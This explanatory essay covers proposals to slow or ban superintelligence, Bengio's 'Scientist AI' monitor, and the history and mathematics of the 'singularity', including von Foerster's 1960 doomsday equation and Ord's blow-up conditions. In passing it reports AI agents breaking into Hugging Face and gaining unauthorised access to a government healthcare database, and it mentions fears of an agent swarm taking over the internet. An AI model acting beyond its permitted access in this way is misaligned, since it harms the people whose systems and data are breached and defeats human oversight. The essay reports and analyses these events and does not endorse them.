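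In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world but have no goals and take no actions. One part would propose theories that might explain the data and estimate how likely each is. Another would use all the plausible theories to answer questions, such as how likely a new drug is to damage the liver. Because the system would consider many theories at once, it should be less likely to rely on a wrong one.

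The obvious objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query the predictor for the action most likely to make the program's owner rich, carry out that action, and repeat. Bengio's group partly anticipates this objection by proposing Scientist AI as a guard. It would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause serious harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. But a guard protects people only from agents that have one, so governments would still need to require developers to install it.

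A third alternative is to enhance people. In 1993 Vinge recommended more work on teams of humans and computers, and suggested allowing them into chess tournaments. For some years such teams beat the best programs playing alone, but engines are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Direct links between brains and computers might let people keep up for longer. Vinge had hoped that enhancement would be clearly safer, but he was disappointed, since enhancing a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

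### Calls for a ban

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the project. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this is not a temporary pause like the one many researchers had requested in 2023. It is not quite a permanent ban either, but the statement leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree or the public approves.

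The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed a call for a ban on superintelligence. The signatories come from different professions and political camps. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* adds former US national security adviser Susan Rice, a Vatican adviser on AI, and several researchers based in China.

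Polls suggest that many of the public agree. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults at about the same time. Sixty-four per cent thought that "superhuman AI" should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation, according to results quoted in the comments on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The wording matters because "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to accept. The 64 per cent also includes both people who want proof first and people who want no superhuman AI at all. YouGov asked British adults a blunter question in January 2025, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI models. Campaigners for tighter control of AI paid for both polls, and most respondents had probably never had to weigh a ban against possible benefits such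 as a cure for cancer.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July break-in at Hugging Face and a list of later incidents, including one in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. No court has ruled on the claims.

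A judge might find that the companies' present agents have harmed people and still take no view on superintelligence. An order against developing superintelligence would be harder to write, because the judge would have to define the term.

### Calls to slow down

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed his call for a slower pace on the day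 he made it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks, announced in November, is harder to judge. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it adds that this figure is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

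The group expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a waiting period before each new model may help with AI research. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei proposes that the law should require 60 to 90. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
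|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 60-day wait can cause a longer delay because it applies again to each new model. Research can still continue during the wait because staff can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates depend on a single model of how AI research speeds up, and Lifland describes his own as highly uncertain.

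Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so if Lifland is right, the United States cannot slow down enough on its own without losing its lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China, and resume, slowly, only if the talks failed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable.

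The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

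Altman joined the calls for limits on self-improvement in a podcast released on 6 December 2026. He said that people were "on the eve of the singularity" and that his confidence in full recursive self-improvement going well was "not super-high", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near*. He wanted common limits on how fast and how far self-improvement may go, and the leading companies would have to agree on them. He thought these limits more important than giving everyone access to a model before its developer uses it for automated research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he called this a regretful conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

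## What people mean by "the singularity"

People use "the singularity" for at least four different claims, often without saying which they mean. When Altman announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. In December he described it as close, and Stanciuc explained it as the point where AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow. These explanations are not equivalent, because a machine could improve itself slowly enough for everyone to follow.

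### Four claims that could be false

| Sense | Claim | It would be false if |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (von Neumann, Kurzweil) | Technology advances faster and faster, until human life changes beyond recognition | Progress slowed down, or sped up without changing life very much |
| Prediction barrier (Vinge) | Once superhuman minds exist, people cannot forecast what happens next | Earlier forecasts of that period proved about as accurate as ordinary forecasts |
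| Intelligence explosion (Good) | AI systems design better successors in rapid succession, until they far exceed human ability | AI took over AI research and progress soon levelled off anyway |
| Finite-time blow-up | Some quantity, such as computing speed, follows a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date | Growth fell well below the curve long before any physical limit |

The oldest sense of the term is accelerating change. Ulam (1958) wrote in *John von Neumann, 1903-1957* that progress seemed to be approaching a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Steady technological improvement would not be enough to qualify. Another sense is growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Chalmers points out that no physical quantity can become infinite if the accepted laws of physics are right. The claim is therefore worth discussing only if it means that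 growth follows such a curve until it nears some physical limit.

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity enthusiasts into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion. Each has a core claim and a stronger one. The strong version of Accelerating Change is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive. The strong version of Event Horizon is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. The strong version of Intelligence Explosion is that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction.

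Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who uses past growth in computing power to forecast the year 2099 must assume that superhuman minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up the trend. He also rejected definitions from which nothing further follows. One such definition, in an old FAQ from a group of technological optimists called the Extropians, was that the singularity is the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow.

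Chalmers instead distinguishes three senses of the word. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, which combines acceleration with a prediction barrier. The moderate sense, which he considers the core one, is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, both speed and intelligence go to infinity. Yudkowsky's schools leave out infinite growth, and Chalmers's loose sense combines two claims, so separating all the claims takes four senses: acceleration, a prediction barrier, an intelligence explosion and infinite growth.

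### Which claims imply which

Accelerating change doesn't require a superhuman mind. Steam engines, telegraphs and antibiotics transformed life while human brains stayed much the same. Acceleration doesn't make the future unpredictable either. Kurzweil relies on it to forecast events decades ahead. It also doesn't lead to infinity, since a quantity that doubles every two years grows by a larger amount each time but always remains finite.

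A prediction barrier does not require runaway growth. Yudkowsky illustrates Vinge's idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. Deep Blue did not get smarter during a game, and a superhuman mind that never improved could be just as hard to predict. Accordingly, in a talk about possible futures for computing, Vinge (2005) assumed only that exponential growth in hardware would continue long enough to create our successors.

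Failed forecasts alone are not evidence of a superhuman mind, because other events can also make the future hard to predict. Few Europeans in 1910, for example, foresaw how the First World War would change the next ten years.

An intelligence explosion would bring accelerating change in AI, but the rest of life might not change faster for some time if progress there is limited by the speed of factories and clinical trials. It need not involve infinite growth. Chalmers distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors design even faster ones in less time, and notes that either could happen without the other. Suppose each generation of machines takes two years to design another that is 10 per cent more intelligent. Intelligence then grows exponentially but is always finite. If each generation is also twice as fast as the last, the design times are two years, one year, six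 months and so on. These add up to four years, so in this model infinitely many generations occur within four years.

It is less clear whether an intelligence explosion would create a prediction barrier. A chess player can't predict a strong engine's moves but can be almost certain of losing. Similarly, people might foresee the result of an explosion without foreseeing the steps.

Finite-time blow-up implies accelerating growth in some quantity, such as population or the size of the economy, but it implies nothing about minds. The equation gives no value after the critical date, so forecasters need a better one. This doesn't show that all forecasting is impossible.

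### What the black hole adds

Vinge took the image of a singularity from physics. In a 1983 passage that Klainerman quotes, he described a transition as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. Later writers often refer instead to the event horizon, which is the black hole's boundary.

A black hole's event horizon is the boundary around the region from which nothing, not even light, can escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes it as a surface made up of the points of no return. A traveller falling into a large black hole would notice nothing unusual as she crossed the horizon. Near a small one, gravity would pull so much harder on her feet than on her head that she would die before she reached it. She couldn't locate the horizon with any instrument she carried, because its position depends on the whole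 future, including what falls in later.

The singularity lies inside the horizon. In Einstein's equations, the curvature of space and time grows without limit as the traveller approaches it. Once she has crossed the horizon, the singularity is in her future and she cannot avoid it. In the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, she would reach it within about a minute, if we ignore the black hole's spin.

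Physicists disagree about how to define a singularity. The most widely accepted definition is based on paths through space and time that come to an end, rather than on infinite values. Many physicists also think general relativity stops being a good description of nature at singularities.

This breakdown of a theory is the part of the metaphor that carries over best. If a formula for economic growth gives infinite output in a certain year, the sensible conclusion is that the formula will fail before then. Vinge (1993) had a similar failure in mind when he wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* of "a point where our models must be discarded".

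Like a traveller crossing a black hole's event horizon, people could pass a point of no return in AI development without noticing. They might no longer be able to stop it if, for example, too many organisations had copies of a dangerous model. But while gravity makes the traveller's fall inevitable, no law of nature forces a society with capable AI to build superintelligence. Anyone who thinks we have already passed the point of no return therefore has to explain what prevents us from turning back.

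The black hole metaphor is least apt as a description of our ignorance about the future. An event horizon hides the inside of a black hole from people who stay outside, but everyone moves into the future. The limit on ordinary forecasting is more like a sailor's horizon, which moves away as the ship approaches it. Vinge claimed that there is also a fixed barrier ahead, "an opaque wall across the future", and that science fiction writers were already running into it.

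### Claims that the singularity has begun or is near

On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, he means the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. This is close to a definition of superintelligence. It includes none of the four claims unless one adds that the future then becomes unpredictable or that the machines rapidly improve themselves.

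Understood this way, Musk's claim could be tested by comparing AI with the best people across most kinds of intellectual work. No public system passes this test even now, so AI had certainly not surpassed human intelligence in February 2025. If Musk meant only that the moment was near, his claim can't be tested unless he gives a date by which it should happen. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces similar remarks by Musk back to 2017.

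A year later, Musk said that a social network where AI agents talk to one another was the beginning of the singularity, as Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*. Vinge did suggest that a large computer network might "wake up" as a superhuman mind. Intellectual work that no person could do would be evidence of this, but conversation alone would not.

#### "Past the event horizon"

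In June 2025 Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He mentioned scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive, and called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he wasn't referring to machines that rewrite themselves unaided.

Accelerating change is the sense that best fits his essay. He described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks like this from every point on it, so no particular point could be a horizon. A rising rate of important discoveries would support his claim. Scientists' reports of their own productivity are weaker evidence, because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

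Altman also remarked that the approach of superintelligence had been "much less weird than it seems like it should be". A traveller might have the same impression while crossing an event horizon or while far from one, so it is weak evidence for either.

In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) thought that Altman might be right and pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune. It starts with an agent that writes code. In each round, the agent examines records of its attempts at a programming test, makes one change to its own code and takes the test again. The program keeps every working version, even those that score worse than the versions they came from, because a poor version may later lead to a good one. After 80 rounds, its score on one test rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

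This is real self-improvement, but it falls well short of an intelligence explosion. The program rewrote the software around a language model, not the model itself. An overall rise of 30 points doesn't show that later rounds were faster or brought larger gains. Klainerman similarly objects that such systems improve parts of their own machinery without coming close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He also requires the process to continue without human intervention. That seems too strict, because progress could keep accelerating even if people still approved every training run.

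#### "In the singularity"

In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News took "the singularity" here to mean an intelligence explosion. If that reading is right, the evidence for his claim would be that AI agents do most of the research behind each new model and that the gains from one generation to the next are getting larger or coming sooner.

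Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied within a week in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argued that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a smarter model requires people to select data and start another training run. They also denied that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a single scale, since AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

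Riemer and Peter are right about the weights, but that doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement. Species evolve even though an animal's genes hardly change during its life. Recursive self-improvement depends on whether today's models help to produce better ones, and Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models generate training data and write some of the code around them.

METR later found that AI agents had helped to double Anthropic's pace of improvement, so the two researchers' broader claim that AI can't make itself smarter is out of date. The Sydney reply is still correct that people start the training runs. A single doubling is also not yet an explosion, which would require the speed-up to continue.

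Riemer and Peter also write that the term "has a precise meaning", which they attribute to Vinge. In their account, a singularity requires machines that improve themselves. Vinge did expect superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones, but his singularity requires only a superhuman mind, which could be an enhanced human mind.

Marcus complained that none of the chief executives had defined "singularity", so he tried several definitions himself. He argued that AI is not beyond human control, because people can still switch it off and a person at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. He added that people have not merged with AI through brain implants, which Kurzweil expects to happen. Marcus also took ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier. A system better than the best humans should manage all ten, but he counted at most two that AI could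 do.

That count predates the autumn's results in mathematics and may now be too low. His conclusion still holds, because Good's definition requires far more than success at most of the ten.

#### "On the eve of the singularity"

In December 2026 Altman said that people were "on the eve of the singularity", although in July he had said they were already in it. The two remarks are consistent only if he meant different things by the word. According to a Chinese translation of the December interview, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could still roughly predict 2025. He said he could not now say with any confidence what would happen by 2029.

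A prediction barrier could make this claim true. The best evidence would be a long record of forecasts, all made three years ahead, that became much less accurate as machines overtook people. Altman's recollection in his 2025 essay is much weaker evidence. He suggested that in 2020, a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded extraordinary, which suggests that people then could not foresee 2025 very well.

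His own record also counts against a complete barrier to prediction. The 2025 essay predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and 2026 did bring them. Stanciuc quotes him saying in December that the order of future inventions is "very unpredictable" but that "the trend seems certain". Vinge made the stronger claim that even careful extrapolation would end in the unknowable.

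Vinge expected some warning signs, with automation taking over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace more quickly. But these signs would also accompany ordinary accelerating change, so they can't show that a prediction barrier is near. He thought the event itself would probably surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who caused it.

Altman treats the loss of foresight as avoidable. One purpose of his proposed limits on superintelligence is to ensure that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future", as Sanders reported in *Newsweek*. This is hard to reconcile with his 2025 claim that people had already passed a point of no return. If they had, limits proposed in December 2026 would be too late to keep them out of the singularity.

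## Growth that would reach infinity in finite time

Of the four senses of "singularity", only finite-time blow-up has an exact mathematical definition. It means growth that passes every finite level before a definite date. Many models of it start from one short equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as the number of people on Earth or the ability of an AI system, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The constant k scales that speed, and the exponent r determines how strongly it depends on A. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles its speed of growth. If r is 2, doubling A makes it grow four times as fast.

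### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

When r is 1, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA. Dividing both sides by A shows that A grows by the same percentage at every moment, like money at a fixed rate of interest. This is exponential growth, and the solution is

A = A₀ × e^(kt)

where A₀ is the starting value, t is the time since the start and e is about 2.718. A doubles every 0.69/k years. It eventually gets enormous, but it is finite on every date.

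When r is 2, it helps to follow 1/A instead of A. As A rises, 1/A falls, and a standard rule of calculus gives the speed of the fall as dA/dt divided by A². Since dA/dt is kA², that speed is simply k. So 1/A falls by the same amount every year:

1/A = 1/A₀ − kt

A straight line that keeps falling must reach zero, and this one does so at time t* = 1/(kA₀). As 1/A approaches zero, A passes every finite number. Turning the equation upside down gives

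A = 1/(k(t* − t))

The graph is a hyperbola, so mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The table compares the two solutions when A starts at 1 and k is 0.1.

| Years since the start | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | No value |

For the first three years the two curves differ by less than 6 per cent, so rough measurements would not show which one a process was following. On the hyperbolic curve, the first doubling takes five years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

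Any r above 1 leads to a blow-up, but the date depends heavily on how far above 1 it is. With the same starting values, A reaches infinity after 10 years if r is 2, after 100 years if r is 1.1 and after 1,000 years if r is 1.01. The time to blow-up is t* = 1/(k(r − 1)A₀^(r−1)). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses this formula to give the latest possible blow-up date for an AI whose ability always grows at least as fast as the equation requires.

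### The population model of 1960

The best-known example of hyperbolic growth concerns people. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might be better at feeding and protecting itself, so the growth rate could rise with the number of people. They fitted an equation based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

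N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is almost exactly the case r = 2. The population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. In 1960, 66.87 years were left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
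| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion |

The formula typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent. According to von Foerster and colleagues, Charlemagne could have used it to predict the final date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backwards for fun, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

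The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. The exact day, Friday 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Cohen also pointed to the paper's margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years, which gives a range from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

Von Foerster did not expect the number of people to become infinite. In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* described the equation as an attention-getting way to warn that accelerating growth leads to trouble. Von Foerster's paper predicted that technology would keep everyone fed, and that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, it proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. This would require families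 to have just over two children on average.

### When and why the curve broke

Population growth stopped being hyperbolic almost as soon as the paper appeared, but the number of people stayed close to the formula for another three decades. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Yet Umpleby's list of the later debate in *Papers on World Population* includes a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday.

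The delay occurred because the population at first grew faster than the formula required. It grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, while the formula required 1.5 per cent in 1960, so the real population built up a lead. The required rate passed 2 per cent in the late 1970s and reached 3 per cent by 1994. By then the real rate had fallen to about 1.5 per cent and the lead was almost gone. Shendruk calculates that, to stay on the curve after that, the population would have needed a doubling time of five years in 2016 and six months in late 2025.

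Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, tested the model on newer data by plotting 1/N, which should fall in a straight line. It does so only from about 1700 to 2000. Population growth suddenly became four times as fast around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The line would reach zero, meaning an infinite population, in 2030, close to the original date, but the data have risen above it since 2000. The pattern von Foerster and colleagues found was therefore real, but it held for three centuries rather than two thousand years.

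Yakovenko suggests that hyperbolic population growth had to end when its characteristic time fell to the length of a human life. On a hyperbolic curve, the characteristic time equals the time left before the curve reaches infinity. It was about 300 years in 1730 and 100 years in 1930, and soon became shorter than a lifetime. From this he predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. That forecast already looks too low, because the United Nations estimates that the population reached about that level in 2025 and is still growing. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

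People's choices explain the timing better than biology does. Kenya's population grew by almost 4 per cent a year around 1980, so biology would have allowed much faster growth than the world ever had. But women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, according to Hart (2026), in *News just in*. Cohen told *Newsweek* that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. That is true of the equation, but the paper recommended almost exactly the family size that people later chose.

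When the date arrived, most commentators treated the prediction as a lesson in extrapolation or a good joke. Hart congratulated humanity on surviving "the infinite population singularity". The historian Alan MacEachern told *Newsweek* that the theatrical date had helped people remember the paper's analysis. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, wrote in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the prediction's failure was part of the point. Von Foerster studied self-regulating systems and wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to what such systems will do. He also wanted people to act before a shortage of resources forced them to.

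### How AI could restart the loop

Hyperbolic growth can arise when two things each speed up the other. Yakovenko derives it from a pair of equations. Technology, F, determines how fast the population grows, while technology itself grows in proportion both to existing technology and to the number of people working on it. In convenient units:

dN/dt = F × N

dF/dt = N × F

The right-hand sides are equal, so N and F always rise by the same amount. Once both are large, they are nearly equal, and replacing F with N in the first equation gives dN/dt ≈ N², the hyperbolic case. If technology stood still, the population would grow only exponentially.

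Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this loop drove growth until about 1960. More people made more discoveries, and the discoveries let farmers feed more people. The loop broke when economic gains began to raise families' incomes instead of leading them to have more children. Machines such as tractors did much of the work that a larger population would have done, but they could not make discoveries.

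Alexander suggests that AI could restore the feedback loop because it might turn money into researchers. A richer economy could buy more computers, run more AI researchers on them, and use their discoveries to get richer still. The AI would not need to be much smarter than people. AI would also avoid the limit Yakovenko proposes, since copying a model is much quicker than raising a scientist.

For AI to produce such growth, it would have to replace human researchers, not just help them. If every project still needed a person to approve the experiments, the number of people would still limit progress. Investment would also have to produce chips and power stations fast enough, and the difficulty of making discoveries could not grow faster than the number of researchers.

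### Solomonoff's machines

In 1985 Solomonoff had already described a similar loop in which computers take the place of people. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. AI researchers then take over the work, at the same pace to begin with. After two years they have doubled the speed of computers, including the ones they run on. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time:

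2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each new term covers half the remaining distance to 4, so the sum gets as close to 4 as one likes but never passes it.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | About 1 million times |

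These machines follow the same curve as the population in the 1960 model. Whenever their speed doubles, the time left before the blow-up halves.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed need not double with each generation, as Ord explains. If the first generation takes two years, and the tenth is a hundred times as fast as the first, the twentieth four hundred times and so on, infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total. But if the tenth is only ten times as fast and the twentieth only twenty times, the total time is infinite and no blow-up occurs.

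The model must fail by the 20th doubling in the table, when the machines would have to design, manufacture and move onto a new generation of chips in two minutes. Thinking faster would shorten the design work, but the factory would still need time to make the chips. The simple version of the model also leaves out the fact that real chipmakers have needed more and more engineers and money to maintain the pace of improvement.

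### Faster than exponential, without a final date

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a blow-up. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. To test other kinds of growth, he adds up waiting times. If A grows at a speed f(A), which may be any formula containing A, then a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small waits:

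t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity on that date, provided that f(A) stays positive and growth never stops. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Comparing how long successive doublings take shows how it works.

| Speed of growth | Relative length of successive doublings | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| kA | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | Infinite |
| kA log A | Roughly 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … | Infinite |
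| kA² | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … | 2 |

The middle row is surprising because its doublings keep getting shorter, yet their total length has no limit. In the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, the terms ⅓ and ¼ add up to more than ½, and so do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The sum therefore eventually passes any number.

Growth of this kind is super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, but the quantity stays finite at every date. Suppose the number of doublings completed so far doubles every ten years. A quantity that starts at 2 (one doubling from 1) would be 4 after ten years, 16 after 20, 256 after 30 and over 4 billion after 50.

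In Ord's example of how A log A might arise, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises slowly as the group grows, in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form of growth. Although no one is more closely associated with the word "singularity", he found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. But the range of formulas between exponential growth and blow-up is narrow, and even slightly diminishing returns could push the growth of A below that range.

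### Why rounds of improvement matter

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, because a company has to design and train a new model before that model can help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and it matters more than the size of the improvements.

If every round takes a year, growth cannot reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. For example, if A starts at 2 and each round adds A², its values after successive years are 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 11 trillion. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², would reach infinity in six months from the same starting value.

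A blow-up therefore requires the generation time to shrink to zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can finish a race that contains infinitely many smaller distances. Solomonoff's machines meet it because each round takes half as long as the last. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on also shrink to zero, but too slowly to meet the condition. The only other requirement is that A would rise above every level if the rounds went on forever, and even small gains can be enough for that.

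Two examples from Ord show that a tiny difference in the length of rounds can determine whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, but A never reaches infinity in finite time because the rounds don't shrink quite fast enough. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is very slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity after about 100 years.

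Yet the first process would seem far more explosive than the second to anyone living through them. If both start at A = 1, four rounds take a little over two years. By then, A has about 620 digits in the first process and has just passed 3 in the second. Whether growth has a mathematical singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Ord similarly argues that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

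Rising growth rates do not show that a blow-up is coming either. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year. But it would never reach infinity, because each month multiplies it by a finite number and only finitely many months pass before any date. A short doubling time is not a sign of blow-up, because the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same, if the improvements become large enough.

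### How an intelligence explosion might end

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. AI research contains improvement loops of very different lengths. It takes decades to develop a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and months to develop a better way of training a model. An agent might rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the agent capable, and without a better model the gains would soon run out.

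A shortest possible generation time would turn a blow-up into ordinary exponential growth, though perhaps at a very high rate. Ord considers the following course plausible:

| Phase | What happens to the generation time | Growth in AI ability |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | It stays at a human pace | Exponential |
| AI takes over the work | It falls towards the pace of machines | Super-exponential |
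| Full automation | It reaches its minimum | Exponential, but much faster than before |
| Saturation | It no longer matters much | Slows down and levels off |

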